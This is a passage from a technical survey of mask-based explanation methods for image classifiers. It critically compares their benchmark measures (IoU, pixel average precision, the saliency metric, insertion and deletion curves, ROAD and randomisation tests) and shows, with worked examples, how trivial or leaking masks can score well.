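Researchers still use joint training because it is fast and needs no separate predictor. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) keeps joint training but changes the fill to try to stop the mask from passing a code to the predictor. A fixed fill such as zero lets the predictor detect which features are hidden. Hide&Seek instead replaces each hidden value with a random draw from that feature's values across the dataset, so the replacement looks like a real value. Masks are soft during training, so each feature becomes a mixture of its own value and the random one. The weight on mask size starts near zero and rises with the square of training time, so the networks learn to predict accurately before they learn to leave features out.

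They tested the method on artificial datasets like those of Jethani and colleagues, where the sign of one feature decides which others matter. If masked features are set to zero, a jointly trained selector and predictor can mask this feature whenever it is positive, and the predictor learns to treat an exact zero as a positive value. Half of the explanations then omit the feature, with no loss of accuracy. INVASE did almost exactly this, marking the feature as important in about 51% of cases, compared with 58% for L2X. The median for both Hide&Seek and REAL-X was 100%. Hide&Seek ran in 5 seconds and REAL-X in 76.

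Ellinson and colleagues prove that leakage is impossible if the mask is binary and the random values come from the distribution of hidden features given the visible ones. The version they use in practice meets neither condition, because its masks are soft and it draws each feature independently. Failing these conditions made little difference in their experiments on tabular data, where Hide&Seek still found the deciding feature more than 99% of the time when every pair of features had a correlation of 0.9.

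Photographs are harder because neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours. Pixels drawn independently would look like static, and a predictor could easily learn to detect where the static begins. The mask's outline could then serve as a code again. A generator that fills the hole to match its surroundings would come closer to meeting the proof's conditions. The image evidence for Hide&Seek comes from MNIST 3s and 8s, where it often highlights the left-hand arcs that distinguish the two digits. These maps look reasonable, as do those of REAL-X, but that does not rule out encoding.

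### Joint training on photographs

*Spatial Attention Noise Masking* (2026) applies joint training to full-size photographs. A U-Net produces the mask, and a ResNet-18 classifies both the original photograph and the masked one. Noise replaces the hidden region and matches the average and spread of the photograph's pixels. The two networks train together on five equally weighted losses: two for accuracy on the original and masked images, one for the difference between their embeddings, and two for the mask's size and smoothness.

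| Top-1 accuracy | Ordinary ResNet-18 | Joint training, full image | Joint training, masked image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.2% | 69.8% | 68.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.5% | 73.8% | 67.0% |
| ImageNet, backgrounds swapped | 57.2% | 57.3% | 60.0% |

On ImageNet, the classifier's accuracy drops by less than two points when the mask hides about half the image. The paper takes this as evidence that the visible regions are causally sufficient for the prediction. The prediction does depend only on the masked image, but that image includes the outline of the noise, and the classifier has trained on thousands of such outlines. A faithful mask would produce high accuracy on masked images, but L2X also produced it with one pixel. Large, smooth masks leave less reason to encode the class in the mask than a single pixel does, so the problem may be slight here. Replacing the visible pixels with a different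 kind of noise, so that only the outline remains, would show how well the classifier can predict the class from the mask's shape alone.

When the researchers pasted objects onto unrelated scenes, accuracy was 60.0% on the masked images and 57.3% on the full images. The mask evidently removes some background that misleads the classifier. This makes the masked prediction more robust, but it also means that the mask leaves out something the full-image prediction depends on. The researchers suggest comparing the two predictions and treating any disagreement as a sign that the hidden region mattered. Agreement doesn't prove that the region was irrelevant, because the classifier could label a full photograph "wolf" because of the snow and the masked one "wolf" because of the animal.

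## Measuring size, sharpness and overlap with objects

Most comparisons in earlier sections relied on localisation error, with a crop-based score as a second check. Researchers also use several other measures, and the same mask can rank first on one and last on another. Many of these measures compare the mask with a person's outline of an object, without running the classifier.

### Boxes and pixels

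Dabkowski and Gal compute localisation error in three steps:

1. Keep the pixels with a mask value above 0.5.
2. Draw the smallest rectangle that contains all of them.
3. Divide the area that this rectangle shares with a human-drawn box by the area that the two cover together. If this ratio, the *intersection over union* (IoU), exceeds 0.5 for any human-drawn box in the photograph, the mask has found the object.

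The error is the percentage of photographs in which the mask fails. Phang and colleagues instead keep the pixels above the mask's average and draw the rectangle around the largest connected piece. One stray pixel in a corner can stretch Dabkowski and Gal's rectangle across the photograph, but it doesn't affect Phang and colleagues' rectangle. However, if a mask keeps a dog's head and tail but hides the body, their rectangle covers only the head or the tail.

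The threshold also matters. In *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) found that fixed thresholds had exaggerated several years of progress in locating objects. On a photograph of a duck, an older method called class activation mapping (CAM) gave high values mainly to the face, while two newer methods spread them over the body. At each method's best threshold, the resulting boxes fit the duck about equally well.

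Choe and colleagues therefore proposed *pixel average precision*, which uses every threshold. At a threshold $\tau$, precision is the share of selected pixels that belong to the object, and recall is the share of the object's pixels that the threshold selects. The measure lowers the threshold step by step and adds up

$$\text{PxAP}=\sum_l \text{Prec}(\tau_l)\big(\text{Rec}(\tau_l)-\text{Rec}(\tau_{l-1})\big)$$

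Suppose four pixels have mask values of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, and the object consists of the first and third. Recall reaches 0.5 at a precision of 1, then reaches 1 at a precision of 2/3, so the score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2/3 = 0.83. Only the order of the values matters, so a mask of 0.55 on the object and 0.45 elsewhere gets a perfect score of 1, the same as a mask of 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere.

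Stalder and colleagues compare a soft mask $m$ directly with the object's outline $g$, which is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. They use a soft version of IoU and the *mean absolute error* (MAE):

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{\sum_i\min(m_i,g_i)}{\sum_i\max(m_i,g_i)},\qquad \text{MAE}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i|m_i-g_i|$$

IoU favours larger masks than MAE does because it can improve when less certain pixels are added. Suppose a pixel belongs to the object with probability $q$. Adding it to the mask lowers the expected MAE only if $q$ is above 0.5, but raises the expected IoU if $q$ is above approximately $J/(1+J)$, where $J$ is the current IoU. At an IoU of 0.38, this threshold is about 0.28.

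### The saliency metric

The crop-based score from earlier sections is Dabkowski and Gal's *saliency metric*. Its formula is

$$s=\log\big(\max(a,0.05)\big)-\log p$$

where $a$ is the crop's share of the image area and $p$ is the probability of the class when the classifier runs on the enlarged crop. Lower is better. Cropping keeps speckled masks from fooling the classifier, because every pixel inside the rectangle stays unchanged. The floor of 0.05 prevents extreme scores for tiny crops.

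For any crop above the floor, the score equals $\log(a/p)$, so halving both the area and the probability leaves it unchanged. A crop of 40% with a probability of 0.9 scores −0.81, while a crop of 10% with a probability of 0.3 scores −1.10. Lower is better, so the smaller crop scores better even though the classifier has lost most of its confidence. The two crops would tie if the smaller one's probability fell to 0.225.

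Area alone can account for most of an improvement in the score. Dabkowski and Gal tested a box covering half the image at the centre of every photograph. It scored 0.645, an improvement of 0.721 on the 1.366 for the whole image. Halving the area accounts for 0.693 of that improvement, and the classifier's confidence hardly changed.

In Phang and colleagues' tests, a similar box scored −0.09, better than the best masking network they compared it with, which scored −0.03. The whole image scored 0.44, so the crop must have reduced the typical probability of the true class from about 0.64 to 0.55, but the smaller area more than made up for this. The box is the same for every photograph and classifier, so it cannot explain anything about either.

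Dabkowski and Gal's masking network, however, scored 0.318, much better than their centre box and close to the 0.284 of the human-drawn boxes. They used a different classifier, GoogLeNet, and different photographs. Phang and colleagues ran this comparison on photographs held out from ImageNet's training set, where the classifier was probably more confident. Dabkowski and Gal also reported a much lower localisation error for the centre box, 46.3% compared with Phang and colleagues' 68.1%. A score therefore means little unless it is compared with a trivial mask's score on the same photographs.

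Cropping can also penalise thin or scattered evidence. For example, a leash running diagonally across a photograph covers few pixels, but the rectangle around it covers most of the image.

### Empty masks and full masks

Stalder and colleagues adapt the saliency metric by replacing the crop's area with the average mask value and running the classifier on the masked image. This fixes the problem with thin shapes but removes the protection against adversarial masks. They add up the probabilities of all classes present because their photographs can contain several.

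The table gives their results for a VGG-16 classifier on 210 photographs from VOC-2007, which has 20 object classes. Grad-CAM is a coarse heat map computed from the classifier's gradients, and iGOS++ runs a separate optimisation for each image. IoU and MAE are percentages.

| Mask | IoU (higher is better) | MAE (lower is better) | Saliency score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 33.7 | −0.85 |
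| Whole image | 33.7 | 66.3 | 0.15 |
| True outline | 100 | 0 | −0.98 |
| Stalder and colleagues | 38.0 | 25.4 | −1.32 |
| Same network, Dabkowski and Gal's loss | 39.9 | 40.4 | −0.31 |
| Fixed-area masks | 35.0 | 36.1 | −0.77 |
| iGOS++ | 24.1 | 29.8 | −1.88 |
| Grad-CAM | 28.8 | 29.5 | −1.41 |
| RISE | 28.6 | 43.0 | −0.82 |

Of the six methods, Dabkowski and Gal's loss has the best IoU and the worst saliency score, while iGOS++ has the best saliency score and the worst IoU. Stalder and colleagues note that the saliency score favours very small masks and IoU favours very large ones. They consider the saliency score unfair to their own method, which also tries to mark less important evidence.

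The trivial masks score surprisingly well. Keeping the whole image gives an IoU of 33.7, which is higher than three of the six methods and only about 4 points below Stalder and colleagues' network. On COCO-2014, a larger collection, keeping the whole image scores higher than their network when the classifier is a ResNet-50 (29.6 against 27.4). An empty mask has a lower MAE on COCO-2014 than any of the six methods, for both classifiers, because objects cover less than a third of the average photograph.

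An empty mask beats three of the six methods on the saliency score, because the floor sets its area to 5% and the classifier still gives the classes present a typical combined probability of about 0.12 on a blank image. The true outline scores worse than three methods, so a low saliency score doesn't show that a mask fits the object.

### No standard measure of sharpness

Stalder and colleagues present sharp edges as a main advantage of their masks, but show this with example images because common metrics may fail to convey it. Phang and colleagues plot how many mask values fall into each of ten ranges, but this does not show whether the intermediate values lie along edges or in large grey areas.

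For a binary mask, several published measures of concentration or focus depend only on size, although their names suggest sharpness. *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* (2022) divides a map's largest value by its average, which gives $1/a$ for a binary mask that keeps a share $a$ of the image. *H-Sets* (2026) uses the Gini index, a measure of inequality, which equals $1-a$ for the same mask. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) includes an entropy that measures how evenly the map's total is spread over the pixels. On a 224 by 224 image, any binary mask that keeps 5% of the pixels scores 20, 0.95 and 0.72 respectively, whether those pixels form one clean disc or 2,500 separate specks. The last of these papers also measures how well a map compresses as an image, which would distinguish the disc from the specks.

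Dividing the squared total variation by the absolute total variation could give a more direct measure of sharpness. Blurring an edge lowers the squared form but not the absolute form, so the ratio is 1 for a mask with only hard edges and 0.1 if every edge takes ten equal steps, however long the outline is. The faint adversarial pattern described earlier, with jumps of 0.02, would score 0.02. But a high ratio would not show that the edges are in the right place.

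Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, measure edges to detect artefacts. Their *hallucination score* is the number of edge pixels that appear in the masked image but not in the original, divided by the number of edge pixels in the original. In one example, a mask without a smoothness penalty produced an artificial barn. Across 500 photographs, masks without this penalty scored extremely high, while the blurry fixed-area masks scored close to zero.

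This score can penalise sharpness. A hard mask edge across a plain lawn counts as a hallucination, but the same edge along a dog's outline does not, because the photograph already has an edge there. A mask can therefore score well by being blurred or by following the photograph's contours, even if the classifier does not use those contours.

Kolek and colleagues also score a mask by dividing the share of the class probability it retains by the share of image information it retains. This score is roughly the reciprocal of the saliency metric. Masks without a smoothness penalty got the best result on one version of the score, but the researchers disqualified them because of their hallucination scores. Ratios of confidence to size evidently need a separate check for artefacts when the classifier runs on the masked image instead of a crop.

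### Whether overlap is evidence of faithfulness

Researchers disagree about what overlap with objects measures. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) lists IoU among the measures of fidelity, or faithfulness. Sarpong and Commey object that such measures conflate faithfulness with plausibility, since a mask can match a human-drawn outline perfectly while the classifier relies on something outside it.

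Stalder and colleagues accept that a faithful mask may cover only an animal's face, but argue that several overlap measures together still allow a standardised comparison of methods. These measures have practical advantages, because they compare every method's masks with the same object outlines and the result does not depend on how removed pixels are filled in.

Overlap can also expose some failures. For example, the adversarial masks that Żołna and colleagues obtained with a frozen classifier had a much higher localisation error than their other masks. Schinagl and colleagues use overlap to check AHA, which they trained on insertion and deletion curves. They take its good segmentation scores as a sign that its maps are not artefacts of that training. These scores are reasonable evidence against speckle, but the outlines may come from AHA's encoder rather than the classifier.

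Somani and Prasad (2025), in *Rethinking Explainer Trust*, argue that overlap and faithfulness are different goals, because a classifier may rely on only part of an object, such as a cat's face or a bird's belly, or may use its surroundings, such as the water around a boat. They warn that pushing an explanation to cover the whole object can make it less faithful. They also argue that poor overlap may mean either that the explanation is flawed or that it has correctly revealed a biased classifier.

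A separate segmentation tool can easily increase a saliency map's overlap with an object. On VOC 2012, Grad-CAM covered only 50 to 60% of the object on average. Somani and Prasad combined several explanation maps and gave their highest and lowest points as hints to SAM2, a general-purpose segmentation model. The resulting masks reached an IoU of 78.4%, compared with 79.4% for a network trained on full human outlines. SAM2 filled in the missing parts of each object without using the classifier, so the added overlap is not evidence of what the classifier relied on.

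Choe and colleagues prove a related limit for maps that score each patch of a photograph by the true probability of the label given that patch. A threshold can recover the object exactly only if every part of the object is at least as strongly associated with the label as every part of the background. Water can be a better sign of "duck" than a duck's feet are, in which case any threshold that keeps the feet also keeps the water, and even a perfect map of the evidence fails to match the duck.

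The paper also tested two baselines that explain no classifier, and their scores support the same point. On OpenImages, a collection with human-drawn outlines, CAM had a mean pixel average precision of 59.1%. A blurred spot in the centre of every image scored 45.8%, and a network trained on just five human-drawn outlines per class scored 68.7%, higher than every method built on a classifier.

The invented photograph of a dog on a leash shows how a shortcut affects these measures. The dog covers 30% of the image and the leash covers 3%. The classifier uses the dog's head and the leash. IoU and MAE are percentages, and the saliency score uses the mask's area instead of a crop.

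| Region kept | IoU with the dog | MAE | Saliency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 30 | 70 | 0.03 |
| Dog plus leash | 91 | 3 | −1.06 |
| Head plus leash | 24 | 25 | −2.10 |
| Head alone | 27 | 22 | −2.30 |

All three measures improve when the mask leaves out the leash, even though the classifier relies on it. The most informative mask, the head plus leash, has the lowest IoU in the table, lower even than that of the whole image. Someone who chose between masking networks by these scores would tend to pick ones that hide the classifier's shortcuts.

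Overlap can also improve without a clear gain in faithfulness. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a brain tumour classifier with and without an extra loss that rewards consistent Grad-CAM maps. With the extra loss, the map's highest point fell inside the tumour in 36.0% of scans, up from 27.2%, and the share of the map's total inside the tumour rose from 11.2% to 18.0%. Of three tests based on the classifier's output, one improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. The differences were small compared with the variation between groups of patients, and the classifier had also changed, so a modest gain in faithfulness is still possible.

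For pituitary tumours, both classifiers were more than 94% accurate, but the map's highest point fell inside the tumour in fewer than 13% of scans. The maps may be poor, or the classifiers may rely on information outside the tumour, which earlier research had shown is enough to predict tumour type in this dataset. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) explain in *SVD-Fusion CAM* that annotations cannot settle such cases because people can mark where a tumour is, but the evidence a classifier relies on is internal to the classifier.

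Overlap is much better evidence of faithfulness when researchers know which part of the image the classifier uses. For example, Schinagl and colleagues trained a classifier to use a white circle on photographs of sunglasses, so a mask's overlap with the circle, rather than with the sunglasses, would be a reasonable test.

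## Testing faithfulness

A faithful mask lets a user predict how the classifier responds when part of the image is removed. Many tests check this directly by removing or restoring pixels and rerunning the classifier. Others test whether the mask depends on the classifier or the class by changing one of them and checking whether the mask changes too.

### Insertion and deletion curves

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced a common removal test in 2018, together with the RISE method. Given a ranking of the pixels, the test restores them from most to least important to produce the insertion curve described earlier, and removes them from the full photograph in the same order to produce a *deletion curve*. A good ranking makes the insertion curve rise early and the deletion curve fall early, so Møller and colleagues use the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve as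 their faithfulness score.

Suppose a photograph of a dog is split into four equal patches: face, leash, body and grass. The classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.90 on the whole photograph. One ranking of the patches is face, leash, body, grass, and another swaps the leash and the body.

| Patches restored or removed | Insertion, leash second | Deletion, leash second | Insertion, leash third | Deletion, leash third |
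|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.35 |

The ranking that places the leash second scores 0.50, and the other scores 0.41. The first ranking scores higher because it shows that this classifier relies more on the leash than on the dog's body. The other ranking would have scored higher on a measure of overlap with the dog.

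Both curves are reliable only if the fill adds no evidence of its own. The insertion curve also favors rankings that put evidence against the class last. Trędowicz and colleagues found that some methods' curves rose above the probability for the full image, because hiding the lowest-ranked pixels removed such evidence.

Rankings that explain nothing can score well too. Gupta and colleagues compared several methods on 1,000 photographs from their ten-class subset of ImageNet:

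| Ranking | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| iGOS++ | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| Phang and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Random | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Dabkowski and Gal | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Gupta and colleagues | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Fong and Vedaldi | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Spot at the centre | 0.74 | 0.66 |

A random ranking beats three of the learned masks on deletion, probably because removing scattered pixels damages the whole image, while removing a compact region leaves the rest intact. Gupta and colleagues conclude that deletion provides little signal on these datasets. On insertion, a spot at the centre of every image does as well as their own masks. The spot's score falls to 0.62 when they crop the photographs so that the objects are no longer central.

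### Minimal deletion sets

Another test removes pixels in order of importance and measures what share must be removed before the classifier's label changes. Møller and colleagues set the removed pixels to zero and found that their ranking method, Ra-NEM, required removing 16.8% of the pixels for a ResNet-50, compared with 24.2% for RISE and 31.3% for integrated gradients, which adds up gradients between a blank image and the photograph. For a ConvNeXt, the figures were 21.2%, 43.8% and 53.2%.

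This test finds how far down a given ranking the label changes, but doesn't search for the smallest possible set. It assumes that a new label means the evidence for the old one has gone. But in the earlier sundae example, where "ice cream" is only just ahead of "chocolate sauce", a tiny disturbance could change the label while leaving most of the ice cream visible.

### Binary masks and tied pixels

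A binary mask divides the pixels into two groups but doesn't rank them within each group. The insertion test restores one patch at a time, so the tester must choose an order for the tied patches. Suppose a mask keeps the face and the leash in the four-patch photograph. If the leash alone gives a probability of 0.40 and the face, leash and grass together give 0.82, the same mask gets an insertion score of 0.80 for the order face, leash, body, grass and 0.73 for the order leash, face, grass, body.

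The problem is worse for small masks. If a mask keeps 5% of the pixels, the remaining 95% of the insertion curve depends on how the software orders pixels with equal mask values. A nearly binary mask has the same problem, because tiny differences between values close to zero determine the order. Gupta and colleagues tried breaking ties in favour of the centre, but this did not improve the scores of the affected methods.

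Møller and colleagues acknowledge that comparing masks with rankings is inherently difficult, but they include two mask methods in their comparison. A fairer test would compare only the masked-in and masked-out images with those from other methods at the same mask size.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed *remove-and-retrain* in 2018 to avoid testing a classifier on photographs with missing pixels when it was trained only on intact ones. The test removes the top-ranked pixels from every training photograph, trains a new classifier on the altered photographs and measures how much accuracy falls.

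Phang and colleagues ran this test on their masks for a frozen classifier and on masks trained against a changing pool of classifiers. Accuracy fell steeply with both, but the masks trained against the pool removed more of the useful information. Those masks are less suited to explaining one specific classifier, so the test evidently measures how much information the removed pixels carry about the label, whether or not the original classifier used that information.

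Removing the marked pixels and retraining the classifier can give a faithful mask a low score. If a classifier recognises wolves only by snow, a faithful mask marks the snow. But a new classifier trained on photographs with the snow removed could learn to recognise the animals and still be accurate, so the mask would appear to have missed the evidence. The test is also valid only if the shape of the removed region doesn't reveal the class.

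### Interpolating the missing pixels

ROAD, which Rong and colleagues proposed in 2022, keeps the original classifier. It fills each missing pixel by interpolating from its neighbours and adding a little noise, which makes the image look less unnatural than a constant colour would. The method assumes that interpolation does not restore the removed evidence.

Trędowicz and colleagues checked this assumption by keeping 10% of the pixels in two arbitrary ways. A small vision transformer still gave the correct class an average probability of 51.6% when the pixels were scattered at random, but only 13.5% when they formed a box at the centre. The average was 58.8% with the authors' own masks, from the per-image method SEAMS, and 28.3% with integrated gradients.

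Interpolation can roughly reconstruct a photograph from evenly scattered pixels, but it can recover little of the rest from a compact region. ROAD therefore favours scattered masks at small sizes, whereas total variation encourages compact ones. This may partly explain why Fong and colleagues' smooth, fixed-area masks averaged only 23.7% on ViT-B/16, a larger vision transformer, compared with 74.2% for SEAMS.

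### Ra-NEM's scores on four classifiers

Møller and colleagues tested Ra-NEM and eight other methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, inserting pixels into a blurred copy of each photograph and deleting pixels from the original by setting them to zero. The table gives the insertion area minus the deletion area for six of the nine methods. IBA limits how much information passes through the classifier, and NEMt is an earlier masking network from the same family as Ra-NEM.

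| Method | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | VGG16 | ViT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.607 | 0.468 | 0.395 | 0.506 | 0.494 |
| IBA | 0.531 | 0.311 | 0.522 | – | 0.455 |
| NEMt | 0.505 | 0.440 | 0.304 | 0.443 | 0.423 |
| RISE | 0.568 | 0.253 | 0.532 | 0.336 | 0.422 |
| Fixed-area masks | 0.436 | 0.251 | 0.474 | 0.384 | 0.386 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.397 | 0.332 | 0.313 | 0.456 | 0.374 |

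Ra-NEM has the highest average, although it places fifth on VGG16, behind Grad-CAM++ and three of the methods in the table. IBA's average excludes the vision transformer because no version of IBA exists for it. On the three classifiers that both methods can explain, Ra-NEM averages 0.490, so its lead over IBA hardly changes.

Two of its three wins are less secure than they appear from the averages. Its advantages over RISE on ResNet-50 and over integrated gradients on the vision transformer were not significant at the 0.001 level, unlike the other comparisons. Five further training runs for ResNet-50 scored between 0.581 and 0.602, all below the reported 0.607 but still above RISE.

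The paper also tests FORgrad, a filter that removes high-frequency noise from gradient-based maps, and reports that it improves three methods on ResNet-50. However, the unfiltered scores in that comparison are averages over all four classifiers. The correct ResNet-50 scores are in the appendix:

| Method | Unfiltered score in the comparison | Unfiltered ResNet-50 score | Filtered score |
|---|---|---|---|
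| Grad-SHAP | 0.343 | 0.389 | 0.354 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.374 | 0.397 | 0.407 |
| Plain gradients | 0.294 | 0.396 | 0.308 |

If the filtered scores come from ResNet-50, the filter helped integrated gradients but made the other two methods worse. Ra-NEM is still far ahead of all three, but the error makes its lead over the unfiltered methods look larger than it is.

The fill changes the scores as well. Møller and colleagues repeated the test on ConvNeXt with the same fill for both curves:

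| Method | Noise | Zero | Blur | Main test (blur and zero) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.429 | 0.466 | 0.261 | 0.468 |
| RISE | 0.266 | 0.267 | 0.198 | 0.253 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.138 | 0.191 | 0.160 | 0.332 |

They conclude that the scores depend on the fill but the order of the methods appears stable. Ra-NEM does come first every time, although its lead over RISE shrinks from 0.199 with a zero fill to 0.063 with a blur fill. The order of the other two is not stable, because RISE beats integrated gradients with each single fill but loses to it in the main test.

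### Training on the test

Ra-NEM learns by maximising the area under the insertion curve, so a high insertion score mainly shows that the training worked and doesn't establish that the curve measures faithfulness well.

Møller and colleagues reply that they test with two curves and two fills, and train with three fills and random mask sizes, so Ra-NEM cannot adapt to one version of the test. They also argue that the best possible curve has the highest accuracy at every mask size, which generalises the usual aim of balancing accuracy against size.

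An experiment in their appendix supports the first part of this reply. When they trained Ra-NEM for ConvNeXt with noise as the only fill, it scored 0.465, almost the same as its 0.468 with all three fills. The main test doesn't use noise, so Ra-NEM's score can't depend on training with the test's own fills.

They also point to Ra-NEM's results on other measures. Its small minimal deletion sets are only weak evidence of faithfulness, because that test also removes pixels in order of importance and replaces them with zero, one of the fills used in training. Ra-NEM's maps also change less on average than the other methods' maps when the researchers add slight noise to the photograph. But a map that always marked the same spot at the centre of the image would never change at all, so stability is not evidence of faithfulness.

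*DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses ten faithfulness measures to build its training data. The researchers generate explanations with existing methods, discard near-duplicates and filter the rest by their scores on all ten measures. They then train a new network to imitate the remaining explanations. A second loss term encourages the total importance of a group of hidden regions to correlate with the change in the classifier's output. They report the best overall faithfulness on 12 tasks, but they evaluate it with the same ten measures, so the result is not an independent check.

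They theorize that one explanation could be the best on all ten measures. This requires each region to have a fixed score, and hiding regions with a larger total score must never have a smaller effect. For some classifiers, no set of scores can do this. Suppose a classifier outputs "seal" if it detects at least one of two faces and at least one of two patches of ice. Hiding both faces or both patches changes the answer, but hiding one face and one patch does not. The two faces would therefore need a higher total score than any mixed pair, and so would the two patches. This is impossible because two mixed pairs can contain the same four regions as the two matching pairs, so their combined scores must be equal.

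### How size and order change the result

Trędowicz and colleagues ran SEAMS for different numbers of optimisation steps on 100 photographs. The table's scores are percentages, and higher is better. The deletion score averages the class probability as pixels disappear from least to most important. The last two columns use ROAD. DAVE is a gradient-based method for vision transformers.

| Method | Deletion score | Top 10% kept | Top 20% kept |
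|---|---|---|---|
| SEAMS, 50 steps | 64.9 | 79.6 | 83.4 |
| SEAMS, 100 steps | 66.5 | 79.7 | 83.9 |
| SEAMS, 200 steps | 68.5 | 79.6 | 82.7 |
| SEAMS, 500 steps | 68.3 | 73.1 | 80.1 |
| DAVE | 61.6 | 60.9 | 73.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 55.3 | 56.0 | 76.4 |
| iGOS++ | 59.3 | 40.1 | 68.6 |

Going from 50 to 500 steps raises the deletion score but lowers the class probability when only 10% of the pixels are kept. Trędowicz and colleagues attribute this drop, all of which occurs after step 200, to sparser masks. If a mask selects 2% of the image and the test keeps 10%, the other 8% must be pixels with mask values close to zero, whose order means little. A mask can therefore do worse on this test because it selects a smaller region than the test keeps.

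Interpolation may contribute too. If longer runs also make the selected pixels more compact, ROAD can reconstruct less of the photograph from them.

SEAMS beats the other methods at every setting, but the ranking of the others depends on what share of the pixels the test keeps. DAVE beats integrated gradients when the test keeps 10% of the pixels but loses to it at 20%.

The order of removal also matters. SEAMS's deletion score removes the least important pixels first, so if both tests use the same fill, it produces the same images as an insertion test in reverse order. The high insertion scores that Trędowicz and colleagues also report are therefore not independent evidence. When they used ROAD to remove the most important pixels first, SEAMS came fourth on ViT-B/16, with an average class probability of 39.7%, compared with 27.4% for iGOS++ (lower is better). SEAMS is designed to find a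 sufficient region, so its mask can leave out a second strawberry or seal. Its weaker result here shows that the mask is not a destroying region, which SEAMS isn't designed to find.

Trędowicz and colleagues also tried changing the selected pixels slightly instead of removing them. An adversarial attack confined to each method's top 5% of pixels succeeded on 85.2% of photographs for SEAMS and 98.8% for integrated gradients. They interpret SEAMS's lower rate as a sign of stable evidence. But one could equally expect an attack to succeed more often on the pixels that matter most, so the result doesn't clearly favor either method.

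### Randomising the classifier

Adebayo and colleagues proposed the *parameter randomisation test* in 2018. It replaces the classifier's weights with random ones and checks whether the explanations change. If they don't, they cannot reflect what the classifier has learned.

As Phang and colleagues randomised their classifier layer by layer, the masks became less similar to the originals. They also compared the original masks with masks for a classifier trained on shuffled labels. The rank correlation between the two, which would be 1 for identical rankings, was 0.04 for the frozen-classifier version and 0.13 for the version trained against a pool of classifiers. Both versions pass these tests, although the second is designed to mark evidence that any classifier could use. A method can therefore pass and still mark pixels that the classifier ignores.

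The rank correlation between the original maps and those for a randomised classifier averaged 0.051 for Ra-NEM and 0.186 for NEMt, but these averages exaggerate the difference. Ra-NEM's average is lower partly because its negative correlation for ConvNeXt (−0.096) partly offsets its positive one for VGG16 (0.182). Its mean absolute correlation is 0.10. The 0.186 for NEMt matches its average over ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt alone, and including its vision transformer result of 0.042 lowers it to 0.138. Ra-NEM's correlation is much closer to zero than NEMt's only on ResNet-50, at 0.091 against 0.302.

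A masking network that takes the classifier's activations as input can pass this test easily. A network that takes only the photograph, such as DeepFaith's, can't pass without retraining, because randomising the classifier doesn't affect its map. A fairer test would train a new masking network for each randomised classifier. If that network still outlined the objects, the outlines would not be evidence of what the original classifier had learned.

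SEAMS comes closer to this version, because it optimises a new mask for every image. On 100 photographs, the correlation between masks for the trained and randomised classifiers was 0.28, and their overlap was 0.04. Trędowicz and colleagues take this as evidence that SEAMS is not just an edge detector. The result rules out a mask that depends only on the photograph, but does not show that the trained classifier's mask is correct.

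### Swapping masks between classes

In the earlier cat and dog test, Stalder and colleagues threshold each mask at nine levels and average the classifier's probability for the class in the photograph. For cats, this probability was 73% without a mask. The table adds figures for two other methods to those given earlier.

| Method | "Cat" mask on cats | "Dog" mask on cats |
|---|---|---|
| Stalder and colleagues | 61% | 6% |
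| Grad-CAM | 44% | 9% |
| RISE | 50% | 42% |
| Same network, Dabkowski and Gal's loss | 73% | 59% |

A large gap between the columns means that the mask depends on the class. By this measure, Stalder and colleagues' masks are by far the most specific. However, their training pushes the mask of an absent class towards zero, so the "dog" mask for a photograph of a cat may be almost empty. Their other results suggest that it is, because the "bottle", "car" and "person" masks also left a probability of about 6% for "cat", close to the 5% that each of the 20 classes would get by chance.

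The test therefore shows that the network recognises which classes are absent, but it is a weaker check of whether the network finds the right evidence for those present. Testing on photographs with both a cat and a dog would be more informative because neither mask should be empty, although a good segmentation network would still pass that test.

### Agreement across runs and classifiers

If a method gives a different mask each time it runs, the mask may reflect chance more than the classifier. Trędowicz and colleagues ran SEAMS with five random seeds on each of two classifiers, ViT-S/16 and ConvNeXt-Tiny. Masks from different seeds on the same classifier had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, depending on which output the masks preserved. The correlation between masks from the two classifiers was only 0.27 to 0.33. The masks therefore depend far more on the classifier than on the seed.

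The agreement between seeds doesn't show that each mask is the only sufficient one. Every run starts from the same uniform mask, and the seed changes only the random distractors, blurs and crops, so all the runs could settle on the same strawberry even if another would be equally sufficient. Starting from different masks would be a harder test.

The disagreement between classifiers' masks is also hard to interpret. Masks for the two trained classifiers have a correlation of about 0.3, close to the 0.28 between masks for a trained and a randomised classifier. Overlap separates the cases better, at about 0.12 between the trained classifiers and 0.04 after randomisation. But the trained classifiers could differ in which artefacts fool them as well as in the evidence they use.

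To examine this, Trędowicz and colleagues scored each mask on the classifier that hadn't produced it. They kept 10% of the pixels and filled in the rest with ROAD:

| Pixels kept | Probability on ViT-S/16 | Probability on ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|
| SEAMS mask for ViT-S/16 | 58.8% | 53.6% |
| SEAMS mask for ConvNeXt-Tiny | 60.3% | 67.7% |
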